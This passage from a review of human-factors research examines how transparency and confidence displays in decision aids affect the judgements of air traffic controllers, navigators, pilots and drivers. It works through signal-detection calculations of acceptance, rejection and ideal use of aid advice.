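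A later European project, MAHALO, tested personalisation and transparency on a larger scale. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli describe its simulations, in which 34 controllers used a machine-learning aid. The simplest of three displays showed the advised heading and speed as a line. The second added the diagram of safe and unsafe options, and the third added text giving the aid's purpose and the closest approach it was aiming for. How closely the advice matched controllers' individual styles affected how well they resolved conflicts and how readily they accepted the advice.

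Zou and Borst (2025), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, report that controllers in MAHALO accepted personalised advice more easily than transparent advice, and that more personalisation might therefore reduce the need for transparency. That conclusion follows only if the aim is to get advice accepted. Controllers can understand a familiar manoeuvre quickly, but its familiarity doesn't show whether the wind forecast is right or whether the other aircraft is about to descend.

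Time pressure is the main argument against showing more. Zou and Borst also describe ARTIMATION, another European project, which compared the bare advice with a map of the paths the algorithm had explored, marked as good or bad, and with a step-by-step preview of the solution and its alternatives. Controllers preferred the bare advice because of time pressure. They considered the fuller displays useful in initial training, and wanted them hidden but available during real operations. The weakness of showing detail only on request, as in the vehicle experiments, is that people have to recognise for themselves when they need it.

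### When the advice is sometimes wrong

In *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested a conflict resolution aid that could give wrong advice. Novices and professional controllers used it under different traffic loads, along with a vertical situation display, which shows the traffic's altitudes. The display provides transparency by giving controllers evidence to compare with the advice. If the aid recommends a climb, for example, the controller can look for another aircraft at the new altitude.

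The experiment addressed a concern known as the lumberjack analogy, that the more work automation takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more it may harm performance when it fails. Trapsilawati and colleagues found that the aid and the vertical display improved performance and situation awareness for both novices and professionals, across traffic loads, even when the aid was imperfect. This is encouraging evidence for combining advice with a means of checking it. However, as in the vehicle experiments, an overall improvement does not show that people rejected more of the wrong advice.

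A related experiment, *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, also found benefits across traffic densities, provided that the aid's reliability was above a certain threshold. The threshold depends partly on how well the controller can reject mistakes. Suppose a controller working alone would resolve 90% of conflicts well. If they follow all of the aid's advice, it has to be right more than 90% of the time to improve on that. Now suppose they accept 95% of correct advice, reject 60% of wrong advice, and resolve the rejected cases as well as they would alone. With reliability r, the share resolved well is

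r × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90) + (1 − r) × 0.60 × 0.90

which exceeds 90% when r is above about 79%. A display that improves correct rejection can therefore make a less reliable aid worth using. The aid might be useful at even lower reliability if it saved the controller time.

### Supervising drone traffic

Airports may soon have to handle drones alongside crewed aircraft. Automation would plan the drones' routes, and a controller would supervise. *Design and Evaluation of an Ecological Interface* reports a simulation at Delft University of Technology in which tower and air traffic controllers kept the drones and crewed aircraft apart. They could use geofences, boundaries that keep drones out of an area. The experiment varied the traffic conditions and the size of the geofences.

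Larger geofences significantly increased average separation, but their effect on efficiency differed between traffic scenarios. A geofence allows for uncertainty by adding distance. Drones must stay out of the whole area, so the controller doesn't need to know exactly where they will fly. The researchers thought that clearer and more predictable drone routes could improve performance further, but they did not vary how much of the routing controllers could see.

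Zou and Borst, also at Delft, asked air traffic controllers and drone experts what they would want to see. They designed 20 items of information about the traffic system and drew 14 of them as sample displays. Participants considered transparency essential, especially when the automation failed. In normal operation, they generally preferred operational information, such as what a drone will do and how that affects other traffic, to explanations of how the algorithm works. This was a survey of opinion, so it can help researchers choose which displays to test but cannot show that they improve decisions.

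### Collision avoidance at sea

International rules determine many ship manoeuvres. When two ships' paths cross, the ship that has the other on its right must give way and should normally pass behind. A decision aid can weigh this rule against safety and efficiency, but a navigator who does not know how the aid weighs them may reject any advice that breaks the rule.

In the first experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the experimenters tried to prevent this by telling participants before the task which three factors the aid considered. Seventy-two psychology students steered a simulated ship with the aid, which gave equal weight to the distance between the ships, the detour, and the preference for turning right. In an earlier study, the aid had ignored the right-turn rule.

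Students followed correct advice to turn left, against the rule, 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier study. They also accepted less of the wrong advice, 68% instead of 85%. The explanation may account for some of the improvement, but the two studies used different groups, and the aid's calculation had also changed. The students still had great difficulty telling good advice from bad, since they accepted 72% of correct advice to turn, only four points more than for wrong advice.

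The experiment also measured how far apart the ships passed, and the results show why acceptance and solution quality need separate scores. When the aid correctly advised a turn, ships passed about 61 pixels apart on the screen if the student followed the advice and 32 if the student rejected it. When it correctly advised staying on course, ships passed about 33 pixels apart if the student complied and 69 if the student turned anyway. The students who turned gained distance but took an unnecessary detour, so whether they were wrong to reject the advice depends on how much the extra distance is worth.

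In the second experiment, 56 students used a similar aid, and half of them also saw its confidence in each recommendation. Seeing these figures made no significant difference to acceptance of the recommendations or to the distance between ships, possibly because of how the experimenters set the figures. The aid showed 65–69% confidence on the hardest problems, where it was right about 59% of the time, and 75–80% on the easiest, where it was always right. The figures therefore varied less than the aid's accuracy, and were never low enough to justify doing the opposite of what it advised.

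The experimenters defined wrong advice by a combined score for distance, efficiency and rules. In the second experiment, when the advice was wrong by this score, ships passed 56 to 58 pixels apart if students followed it but only about 21 pixels apart if they rejected it. If distance matters most, some acceptances that count as misuse may have been sensible.

### Navigators reading an autonomous ship's plans

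Students in an online task know much less than navigators about traffic at sea. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, began with the work of real navigators. It included observation and interviews with 11 navigators, and five helped develop the displays, which were meant to help a person supervise a ship that avoids collisions by itself. Slides from DNV (2023), a ship classification company, divide what a collision-avoidance system can show into the objects it has detected, its assessment of the risk, the actions it plans and their execution.

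In the 2024 experiment that followed, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. It also used four levels of transparency, which varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

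Greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. It did not always improve task performance, because navigators took longer to understand the decisions and planned actions when the display included the reasoning. Complex traffic reduced situation awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency. Transparency offset the effect of complexity only on how well navigators understood the system's reasoning.

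A supervisor probably has time for the extra reading ten minutes before the closest approach but may not with 30 seconds left, so Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in time-critical uses. Their navigators also only had to interpret the system's plans, not accept or reject them. The experiment is good evidence that professionals understand a system better when they can see its reasoning, but it doesn't show whether they would stop more of its bad manoeuvres.

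One way to save navigators time is to put the most urgent information where they are already looking. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes marking the distance and time of closest approach on the chart and showing the collision rule behind each manoeuvre. It also proposes adjusting the amount of explanation to the operator's estimated mental state. An operator under strain would then see less detail, which could save time but could also remove the evidence needed to catch a mistake.

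### When two information sources disagree

Operators also face conflicts when two sources give them different information about the same situation. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 airline, corporate and private pilots about such conflicts they had experienced in the cockpit. Weather was the most common subject. Typically, a certified display in the instrument panel showed different information from an uncertified application on an electronic flight bag, the portable device pilots use for charts and other flight information.

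Most pilots trusted the certified source, citing its accuracy, reliability and recency, and their knowledge of where its information came from. They acted on it partly because they trusted it, partly because their training and the rules required it, and partly because it indicated the greater hazard. Merging the two sources into one weather picture would spare pilots this comparison, but it would also hide the disagreement from them.

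A simple calculation shows what they would lose. Suppose the panel correctly reports whether there is a storm ahead in 95% of cases, and the application does so in 85%. Assume that their errors are independent, that each is as likely to miss a storm as to give a false alarm, and that storms and clear weather are equally common. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases.

| | Cases | Panel right | Share |
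|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | 8,150 | 8,075 | 99% |
| Sources disagree | 1,850 | 1,425 | 77% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

A merged display that always adopted the panel's answer would be right 95% of the time, but the pilot could not tell whether a given answer was 99% or 77% likely to be right. The difference can change the right decision. If the panel shows clear weather and the application shows a storm, the chance of a storm is 23%. Under the cost rule for alarms, the pilot should then avoid the area if flying into a storm is more than about 3.4 times as bad as an unnecessary detour. If both sources show clear weather, the chance of a storm is below 1%, and the detour is justified only if flying into a storm is more than 100 times as bad.

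The survey did not test merged displays, so the case against them rests on reasoning rather than measured decisions. A pilot with little time may be better off with one good merged answer than with two to compare. A display could show the merged answer prominently and mark the areas where the sources differ. It should also show the source and age of each report, because two sources that draw on the same old radar image will agree even when the weather has changed.

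## Numeric confidence for pilots in icing and drivers taking over control

If two weather displays disagree and the better one is right in 77% of such cases, a pilot would benefit from knowing that figure. An aid could calculate and display it. The figure improves decisions only if operators can read it in time and take it into account.

Designers of fighter cockpits faced this problem early, because software that combines sensor readings hides how good each reading was. *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) describes two options that researchers set out in 1987. The software could attach a probability to each course of action and let the pilot choose, or it could resolve the uncertainty by its own rules. The second option saves the pilot work but hides how close the decision was. Many pilots said they would rather see the probabilities.

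### Percentages, ranks and categories

Selcon (1990), in *Decision Support in the Cockpit*, aimed to support decisions in fast jets but tested participants on everyday driving and navigation decisions, with and without a probability beside each option. When the probabilities clearly separated the options, participants decided faster, felt more confident and remembered the details of the decision just as well. When the probabilities were nearly equal, participants took longer, and according to Endsley and Kiris they were slower than with no probabilities. The National Academies reverse this result in their review, writing that decision time increased when confidence was high. In summarizing the study, Selcon links the delay to small differences between the options.

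An aid might give three routes confidence figures of 35%, 33% and 32%. If the figures are calibrated, choosing the second route instead of the first lowers the chance of being right by only two percentage points. The operator therefore gains almost nothing by comparing the figures for longer, and extra time is worthwhile only if it is spent on other evidence.

Endsley and Kiris compared four ways of showing an aid's confidence with a display that left it out. Forty-five US Air Force pilots and 45 students chose among three options for each of ten pictures of a fighter's tactical display, then for each of six written driving problems. Each participant saw only one format. In one driving problem, the driver is late and can afford only four gallons of fuel. The freeway takes 2 hours 10 minutes but needs 4.2 gallons, a two-lane highway takes 2 hours 30 minutes and needs 3.2 gallons, and a smaller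 road takes over three hours. The aid's confidence is 25% for the freeway, 63% for the two-lane highway and 12% for the smaller road.

| Format | What the participant saw | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Category | High, medium or low | 10.0 s |
| Rank | 1, 2 or 3 | 12.3 s |
| No confidence | The options only | 12.9 s |
| Bar | A thermometer for each option | 14.0 s |
| Percentage | A figure such as 75% | 14.7 s |

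People responded significantly faster with categories than with any other format. Responses with percentages or bars were not significantly slower overall than responses with no confidence information, but they were slower in the fighter task. These comparisons are less certain than they look. Only 18 people used each format, so one or two slow readers could have shifted a group's average. The analysis also treated the 1,425 response times as independent, although each person contributed up to 16.

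No format changed which options people chose. The driving problems left little room for improvement, since students missed the best option only 9% of the time and pilots 5%. The fighter pictures left much more, since students missed the best option 42% of the time and pilots 23%. Yet students were as likely to choose a low-probability option when they could see the probabilities as when they could not. Endsley and Kiris suggest that the students may have guessed, distrusted the aid or not cared about the result. Students would have missed the best of three options 67% of the time by pure guessing, so they must have got some information from the pictures.

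Endsley and Kiris recommend showing confidence as categories when speed matters, and question whether designers should show probabilities at all. Their experiment supports the recommendation better than it supports the doubt about probabilities. They scored participants on choosing the aid's top option, so the results do not show whether any format helps people reject wrong advice. Categories also discard information, as when the traffic lights gave two different scores the same colour.

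### Confidence that changes during an icing approach

When ice forms on an aircraft, a pilot who accepts a decision aid's wrong diagnosis can make a stall worse. Ice on the wing or the tail can cause that surface to stall, which means it loses much of its lift, and the two stalls require nearly opposite recoveries. The pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall, but generally pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps to recover from a tail stall.

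*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display describing the icing, and nine had a command display recommending what to do. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and when pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition.

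*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether confidence information could reduce this harm. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, helped them detect and handle the icing. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other fifteen also saw a continually updated graph of its confidence, which showed whether it was high, low or variable.

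Pilots with the updated graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports that they were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. The evidence is valuable because it covers how pilots controlled the aircraft as well as whether they agreed with the aid. Both groups had an aid, so the comparison shows the benefit of updated confidence over a single reliability figure, not over flying without advice.

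The improvement had a drawback, because many pilots reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right. The table illustrates the effect of this rule in 100 cases, assuming that 70 have high confidence and 30 low, that the aid is right in 89% of the high-confidence cases and 25% of the low-confidence ones, and that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right response.

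| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Correct if the pilot accepts everything | Correct if the pilot rejects low-confidence advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 62.3 | 7.7 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Low confidence | 7.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Total | 69.8 | 30.2 | 69.8 | 84.8 |

In this example, rejecting low-confidence advice adds 15 correct decisions, but it also discards 7.5 correct recommendations, about 11% of all the correct advice. The pilot can recover some of these only with evidence from outside the graph, such as how the aircraft responds to the first control movement. The readiness to reverse a failed response may therefore have reduced the harm from this rule, although a reversal takes height and time that a pilot on approach may not have. In some later experiments that found no benefit from confidence information, even low-confidence advice was more likely to be right than wrong.

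### The best a person and an aid could do together

Ideally, operators would combine the aid's opinion with their own, giving more weight to whichever was stronger in that case, instead of just obeying or rejecting the aid. Signal detection theory gives an upper limit on how well this can work. In this calculation, d′ measures how well a person, an aid or the two together distinguish two states of the world, such as a safe bag and a dangerous one. For the vehicle aid, d′ measured how well the person told correct advice from wrong advice.

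Suppose the person and the aid each form an impression of how dangerous the bag is, and both impressions have a random spread of 1. The final decision depends on a weighted sum of the two, with weights a and b. On average, the sum differs between dangerous and safe bags by

a × d′(person) + b × d′(aid)

If the errors of the person and the aid are independent, the spread of the sum is √(a² + b²). The joint d′ is the difference divided by the spread. It is largest when each weight is proportional to that party's own d′, which gives

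best joint d′ = √[d′(person)² + d′(aid)²]

A person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0 could therefore reach a joint d′ of √(2.25 + 4), or 2.5. If safe and dangerous bags are equally common and neither the person nor the aid is biased towards either answer, the person alone would be right 77% of the time, the aid alone 84% and the two together 89%. The weights do not have to be exact, because equal weights would still give a joint d′ of 3.5/√2, or 2.47.

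The assumption of independent errors matters more. If the same bags tend to mislead both the person and the aid, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the limit falls from 2.5 to about 2.1. The person then adds little to what the aid could do alone. The operator also needs to know how strong the aid's evidence is in each case, which a confidence figure can show.

### Ratings, odds and percentages

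*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with this limit in three experiments, with 113 participants in total. Participants judged whether images of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The difference was hard to see because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. The aid was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3). Its errors were independent of the participants' errors because the computer generated them separately from the details of each image.

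In Experiments 1 and 3, the aid gave an answer and a rating of its strength, such as "Orange 2.14". In Experiment 2 it gave only the answer. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after each one whether they were right. In Experiment 3 they also gained or lost points.

The first two rows of the table give approximate results from the experiments. The other rows are calculations for a person whose own d′ is 2.0.

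| How the person decides | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 84% | 2.0 |
| With the aid, as participants did | 90% | 2.6 |
| Always accepts the aid's answer | 93.3% | 3.0 |
| Makes the best use of the answer without a rating | 94.9% | 3.3 |
| Accepts answers rated 0.5 or higher, and otherwise decides alone | 95.6% | 3.4 |
| Makes the best use of the answer and the rating | 96.4% | 3.6 |

The aid helped, but participants would have done even better by accepting all its answers. Averaged across participants, d′ rose by 0.54 with the aid but remained 1.00 below the limit, so they gained about a third of the possible improvement. Their main error was disuse, as they leaned towards the aid's answer only about half as far as they should have for an aid this reliable.

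The ratings made no clear difference. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings, and by 0.55 in the one without. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that participants probably ignored the ratings. The experiments could have missed a small benefit, since the comparison of Experiments 1 and 2 is compatible with ratings that improved d′ by up to 0.27. But even perfect use of the ratings would have added only about 0.31 to the d′ possible with perfect use of the answers alone. Most of the shortfall from perfect use therefore came from participants giving the answers too little weight, which a rating does not correct.

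The ratings may also have been hard to interpret. Participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely. The table converts three of the aid's ratings into odds and percentages.

| Rating | Odds that the aid is right | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 1.22 | 39 to 1 | 97.5% |
| 2.14 | About 610 to 1 | 99.8% |

People have good reason to rely on their own impression if it clearly differs from an answer the aid rates at 0.30, but to accept an answer rated at 2.14 almost regardless of what they see. The ratings don't make this obvious, so in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), Bartlett and McCarley tested other formats, including percentages and odds such as 39:1. These did not improve use of the aid either, so the unfamiliar scale cannot be the only reason people use it poorly.

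Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people save effort by not reading and remembering the number. The aid's high reliability may have encouraged this. Its rating would be below 0.5 on only about 14% of images, so on most trials a participant who read the number would learn only that the aid was probably right, which was already in the instructions. A display that highlighted only the doubtful cases would require less reading.

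People who give every aid too little weight lose most when the aid is best. In another experiment, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, used aids with reliabilities of 60%, 85% and 96%. The two better aids improved people's discrimination, but the 60% aid did not. The 60% aid has a d′ of about 0.5, so by the formula it could raise a person's d′ from 2.0 to only 2.06. The 96% aid could raise it to 4.0.

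*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also found that people made less than ideal use of an aid, so the problem is not limited to coloured dots. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, tried a wider range of formats for showing confidence, including numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, verbal categories and drawings of faces. Participants used an aid to choose prescription drug plans, and could accept its advice, reject it or look at the plan data. No format produced more appropriate trust or better decisions than a display with no confidence information. Price recommends testing any new format against such a display, because comparing formats only with each other can identify the best one without showing that it is better than none.

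### A heartbeat for an automated car

In a conditionally automated car, the driver may do other things while the car drives but must take over on request. The main concern is whether the driver is already watching the road when the request comes, since the driver has no recommendation to judge.

In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested an uncertainty display for this situation with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes while participants looked for targets on a tablet. Fog, which can interfere with the car's sensors, reduced visibility by varying amounts. Half the participants saw an animated heartbeat and its rate on the instrument panel. The rate was 50 beats per minute when visibility was best and rose through 80 and 110 to 140 in the thickest fog. The panel also flashed red for half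 a second whenever the rate increased.

This number works much like a graded alarm with four levels. A driver can tell that 140 is worse than 110, but not how likely the car is to fail at either level. Because the number is not a probability, it cannot be calibrated the way 90% can.

At the end of the drive, after 40 seconds of thick fog, the car signalled the driver to take over. The car was then seven seconds, or about 220 metres, from a stopped vehicle, and another vehicle was passing on the right. The table compares the two groups.

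| Measure | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the traffic answered correctly, in a test midway | 49% | 68% |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s (not a significant difference) |
| Shortest time to collision during the takeover | 1.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Rated effort, out of 7 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

Drivers with the display did not react significantly sooner, but they kept a larger safety margin and steered less sharply, probably because they knew more about the traffic when they took over. Eye tracking supports this explanation. When the fog thickened, these drivers spent about 22 percentage points less of their time looking at the tablet and looked at the road more. Drivers without the display hardly changed where they looked, although they could see the same fog through the windscreen. The display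 seems to have shown drivers that fog was a problem for the car.

Drivers with the display solved fewer search problems throughout the drive, even when the heartbeat was at its slowest, and said they disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues conclude that the display increased workload, but only one of the six aspects of workload they measured, effort, differed significantly. Ratings of mental demand were almost the same (4.9 against 4.7).

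The experiment's conditions also favoured the display, because every driver met the fog in the same order and the only failure came when the display was at its maximum. On real roads, a car might show 140 many times without needing help, and drivers could learn to ignore it as they ignore false alarms. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the number, the animation and the red flash, and the flash alone may have prompted some drivers to look up.

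### Watching a display and judging a recommendation

A pilot who sees "75%" beside a recommendation is already looking at the screen and needs to read the figure only once. A driver has to notice a change while doing something else. Each look takes attention from the road or the other task, even if the figure has not changed, so longer drives take more attention in total. Before the takeover request, drivers in the heartbeat experiment spent 12% of their time looking at the display. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up this effort in a car that nearly always drives safely.

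The display is more useful if it changes early. Suppose a driver checks it every 20 seconds. If the heart rate rises 40 seconds before a takeover request, as it did in the experiment, the driver will see the change in time. If it rises only seven seconds before, the driver will see it in time only about a third of the time. A confidence figure attached to a recommendation does not have this problem, because it appears when the decision has to be made.

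The two uses also need different measures. Every driver in the experiment had to take over, so there was no wrong advice to reject and no correct rejection rate to calculate. The benefit of the heartbeat is compatible with Bartlett and McCarley's results, because people may ignore a number when choosing between two answers but still treat it as a reason to look up from a tablet.

Some displays may let drivers look away more without making takeovers worse. Kunze and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which a display showed uncertainty as seven bars. Drivers with the bars spent longer on other tasks than drivers without them, yet took over faster. This is better for both safety and convenience, but it makes drivers depend more on the display. If the display shows low uncertainty just before an unexpected failure, a driver who has learned to rely on it may be looking elsewhere.

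*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026), a study summary by the driver-monitoring company Seeing Machines, similarly warns that using an uncertainty display alone during everyday activities may reduce attention to driving and lead drivers to misjudge the situation. When the system interrupted the activity, drivers switched back and forth between it and the road. Combining interruptions with an uncertainty display looked more promising, because drivers then also stopped the activity more often by choice. The company says further research must establish whether this makes takeovers safer.

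Another approach presents uncertainty without requiring the driver to look straight at it. Kunze (2019) argues in the thesis *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving* that drivers busy with other tasks are likely to miss changes on displays that need their direct attention. Kunze's group has therefore explored displays at the edge of vision and a vibrating seat. These could alert a driver who is looking at a tablet, but they can convey only a few levels of uncertainty clearly. That may be enough for a driver who needs to know when to watch the road, though not for a pilot who wants to weigh an aid's diagnosis against other evidence.

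## Process detail and confidence in the same experiment

A confidence label might be more useful to an operator who can also see how the aid reached its advice. A low label would prompt the operator to look for a mistake, and the decision path would make it easier to find. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this idea with a choice between two uninhabited vehicles. It varied both the labels and the process detail, which is how much of its calculation the aid displays.

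Each of 131 students completed 100 missions with less detail (only the weights of the three scores) and 100 with more (the full calculation as a graph). The aid was right on 75% of missions in both blocks. For 67 of the students, each recommendation carried the label "somewhat confident" (60%) or "highly confident" (90%), while the other 64 saw no labels. After each mission, all students learned whether the aid and their own choice had been right.

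The experimenters chose at random which correct and which wrong recommendations received each label, keeping the totals fixed. A label was therefore related to whether the advice was right, but not to how difficult the mission was.

### More detail helped, but labels made no overall difference

The table gives average results. The row for correct decisions is calculated from the two rows above it. The hit rates for the two levels of detail follow *Correction* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2025), because the original paper printed them the wrong way round.

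| Measure | Less detail | More detail | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 88% | 89% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 87% | 84% | 85% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 11.3 s | 11.1 s |
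| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0–100) | 58 | 61 | 59 | 59 |

More detail had a statistically significant effect on every measure the researchers tested except correct rejection. In 100 missions, it led students to accept about four more good plans but reject almost the same number of bad ones. Correct rejections would have risen by about five percentage points, but students also became more inclined to agree, which cancelled most of that gain, as in the pooled analysis of the vehicle experiments.

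*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a partly similar result for written explanations of AI advice. People accepted 74.6% of correct advice with an explanation and 69.9% without one. Their odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%, but there was no evidence that they got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, whereas d′ improved in the vehicle experiment.

The labels had no significant overall effect on any measure.

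### How students used the labels

Students did pay attention to the labels, because they treated the two kinds of recommendation differently.

| Measure | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong recommendations per 100 missions | 30 and 20 | 45 and 5 |
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
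| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time to a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 88% |
| Correct decisions if students had accepted everything | 60% | 90% |

With the lower label, students rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice. They took longer and reported a higher workload, but their d′, which measures how well they told correct advice from wrong, was not significantly higher.

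The comparison of d′ is imprecise because each block contained only five wrong recommendations marked "highly confident". The usual adjustment to rates of exactly 0 or 1 is larger when there are fewer cases, so a student who judged every recommendation correctly would have a d′ of about 3.6 on the "highly confident" missions and 4.1 on the others. A small difference in d′ between the labels therefore means little.

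The last two rows show that students would have been slightly more accurate on "highly confident" missions if they had accepted all the aid's advice. On "somewhat confident" missions, using their own judgement made them about 22 percentage points more accurate than they would have been if they had accepted it all.

### When a label can change the best decision

If accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one do equal harm, Plan A is the better choice based on either label alone. A label can therefore change the best decision only if the operator has some evidence for Plan B.

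The strength of that evidence can be expressed as a ratio: how many times more likely the operator would be to see it if Plan B were better than if Plan A were. For example, an operator may think the aid has missed a rain symbol but be unsure whether the symbol lies on the vehicle's path. If this impression is twice as common when Plan B is better, its strength is 2. The odds that Plan A is right, once the operator takes the evidence into account, are

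odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence / strength of the evidence

Without labels, the odds start at 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. Evidence of strength 2 lowers them to 1.5 to 1, so the operator should still accept Plan A. With the label "somewhat confident", the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The same evidence lowers them to 0.75 to 1, and the operator should choose Plan B. The table shows the best choice for three strengths of evidence.

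| Label | Odds that Plan A is right | Strength 2 | Strength 5 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" | 1.5 to 1 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| None | 3 to 1 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| "Highly confident" | 9 to 1 | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The lower label therefore changes the best choice only when the strength of the contrary evidence is between 1.5 and 3, and the higher label only when it is between 3 and 9. Whatever the label, the operator should accept the advice if the evidence is weaker than 1.5 and reject it if the evidence is stronger than 9.

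Dividing the odds in this way is valid only if the label and the operator's evidence are independent given which plan is better. That was a reasonable assumption here because the labels were assigned at random. A real aid may be less confident on the same missions that people find difficult, in which case the operator would count the same doubt twice.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibrated confidence can leave even a rational person unable to make the best decisions. One solution is to calibrate the aid's confidence separately at each level of the person's own confidence, so that it matches actual results both when the person feels sure and when they feel unsure. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this adjustment with 703 people playing an online card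 game and found that it improved their results.

### How much the labels could have added

The students' practice results give a rough idea of how good their own evidence was. Before they worked with the aid, they chose the better vehicle on about 83% of 20 practice missions, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives a formula for the ideal criterion after each type of cue from an aid. Applied to the vehicle task, it is

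ideal c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the probability that Plan A is right and ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares the students with an ideal operator who has equally good evidence.

| Label | Ideal c | Students' c | Correct advice accepted: ideal | Students | Wrong advice rejected: ideal | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" | −0.21 | −0.23 | 88% | 87% | 77% | 74% |
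| None | −0.58 | −0.31 | 94% | 88% | 65% | 73% |
| "Highly confident" | −1.15 | −0.53 | 98% | 91% | 42% | 64% |

The students responded almost ideally to the lower label but were too sceptical of the higher one. They shifted their criterion between the two labels by only about a third as much as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier experiments in which people also adjusted to an aid's advice in the right direction but not far enough.

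The ideal operator accepts 58% of the wrong recommendations marked "highly confident", because only one in ten recommendations with that label is wrong and rejecting more of them would mean rejecting more good plans too.

Even perfect use of the labels would have raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. The ideal operator is right on 86.5% of missions without labels and 88.1% with them. The labels change this operator's choice on only about seven missions in 100, and the new choice is right on only about 60% of those.

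Advice marked 60% also carries little information. On these missions, the ideal operator is right 83.5% of the time, barely more often than the students were without an aid. This fits Bartlett and McCarley's earlier finding that a 60% reliable aid did not improve people's discrimination.

Perfect use of the labels would have raised d′ by about 0.18 over all missions. The experiment would probably have missed a gain that small, because the difference between the two groups' averages had a standard error of about 0.15. The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from these labels, but not against a small one. These calculations are approximate, since students probably improved with practice and the graph gave them evidence they did not have during training.

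### Why detail and labels did not reinforce each other

If the lower label had led students to check the graph for mistakes, more detail should have helped them most on missions with that label. The results in the group with labels do not fit that prediction.

| Measure | Label | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | "Somewhat confident" | 85% | 89% |
| | "Highly confident" | 89% | 93% |
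| Wrong advice rejected | "Somewhat confident" | 74% | 75% |
| | "Highly confident" | 62% | 67% |

More detail raised the hit rate by four points under both labels. It barely changed how much wrong advice students rejected when the label was low, though a closer look at the graph should have helped most there. Detail raised the hit rate slightly less for students with labels (from 87% to 91%) than for those without (from 85% to 91%). This difference was borderline significant and in the opposite direction from reinforcement.

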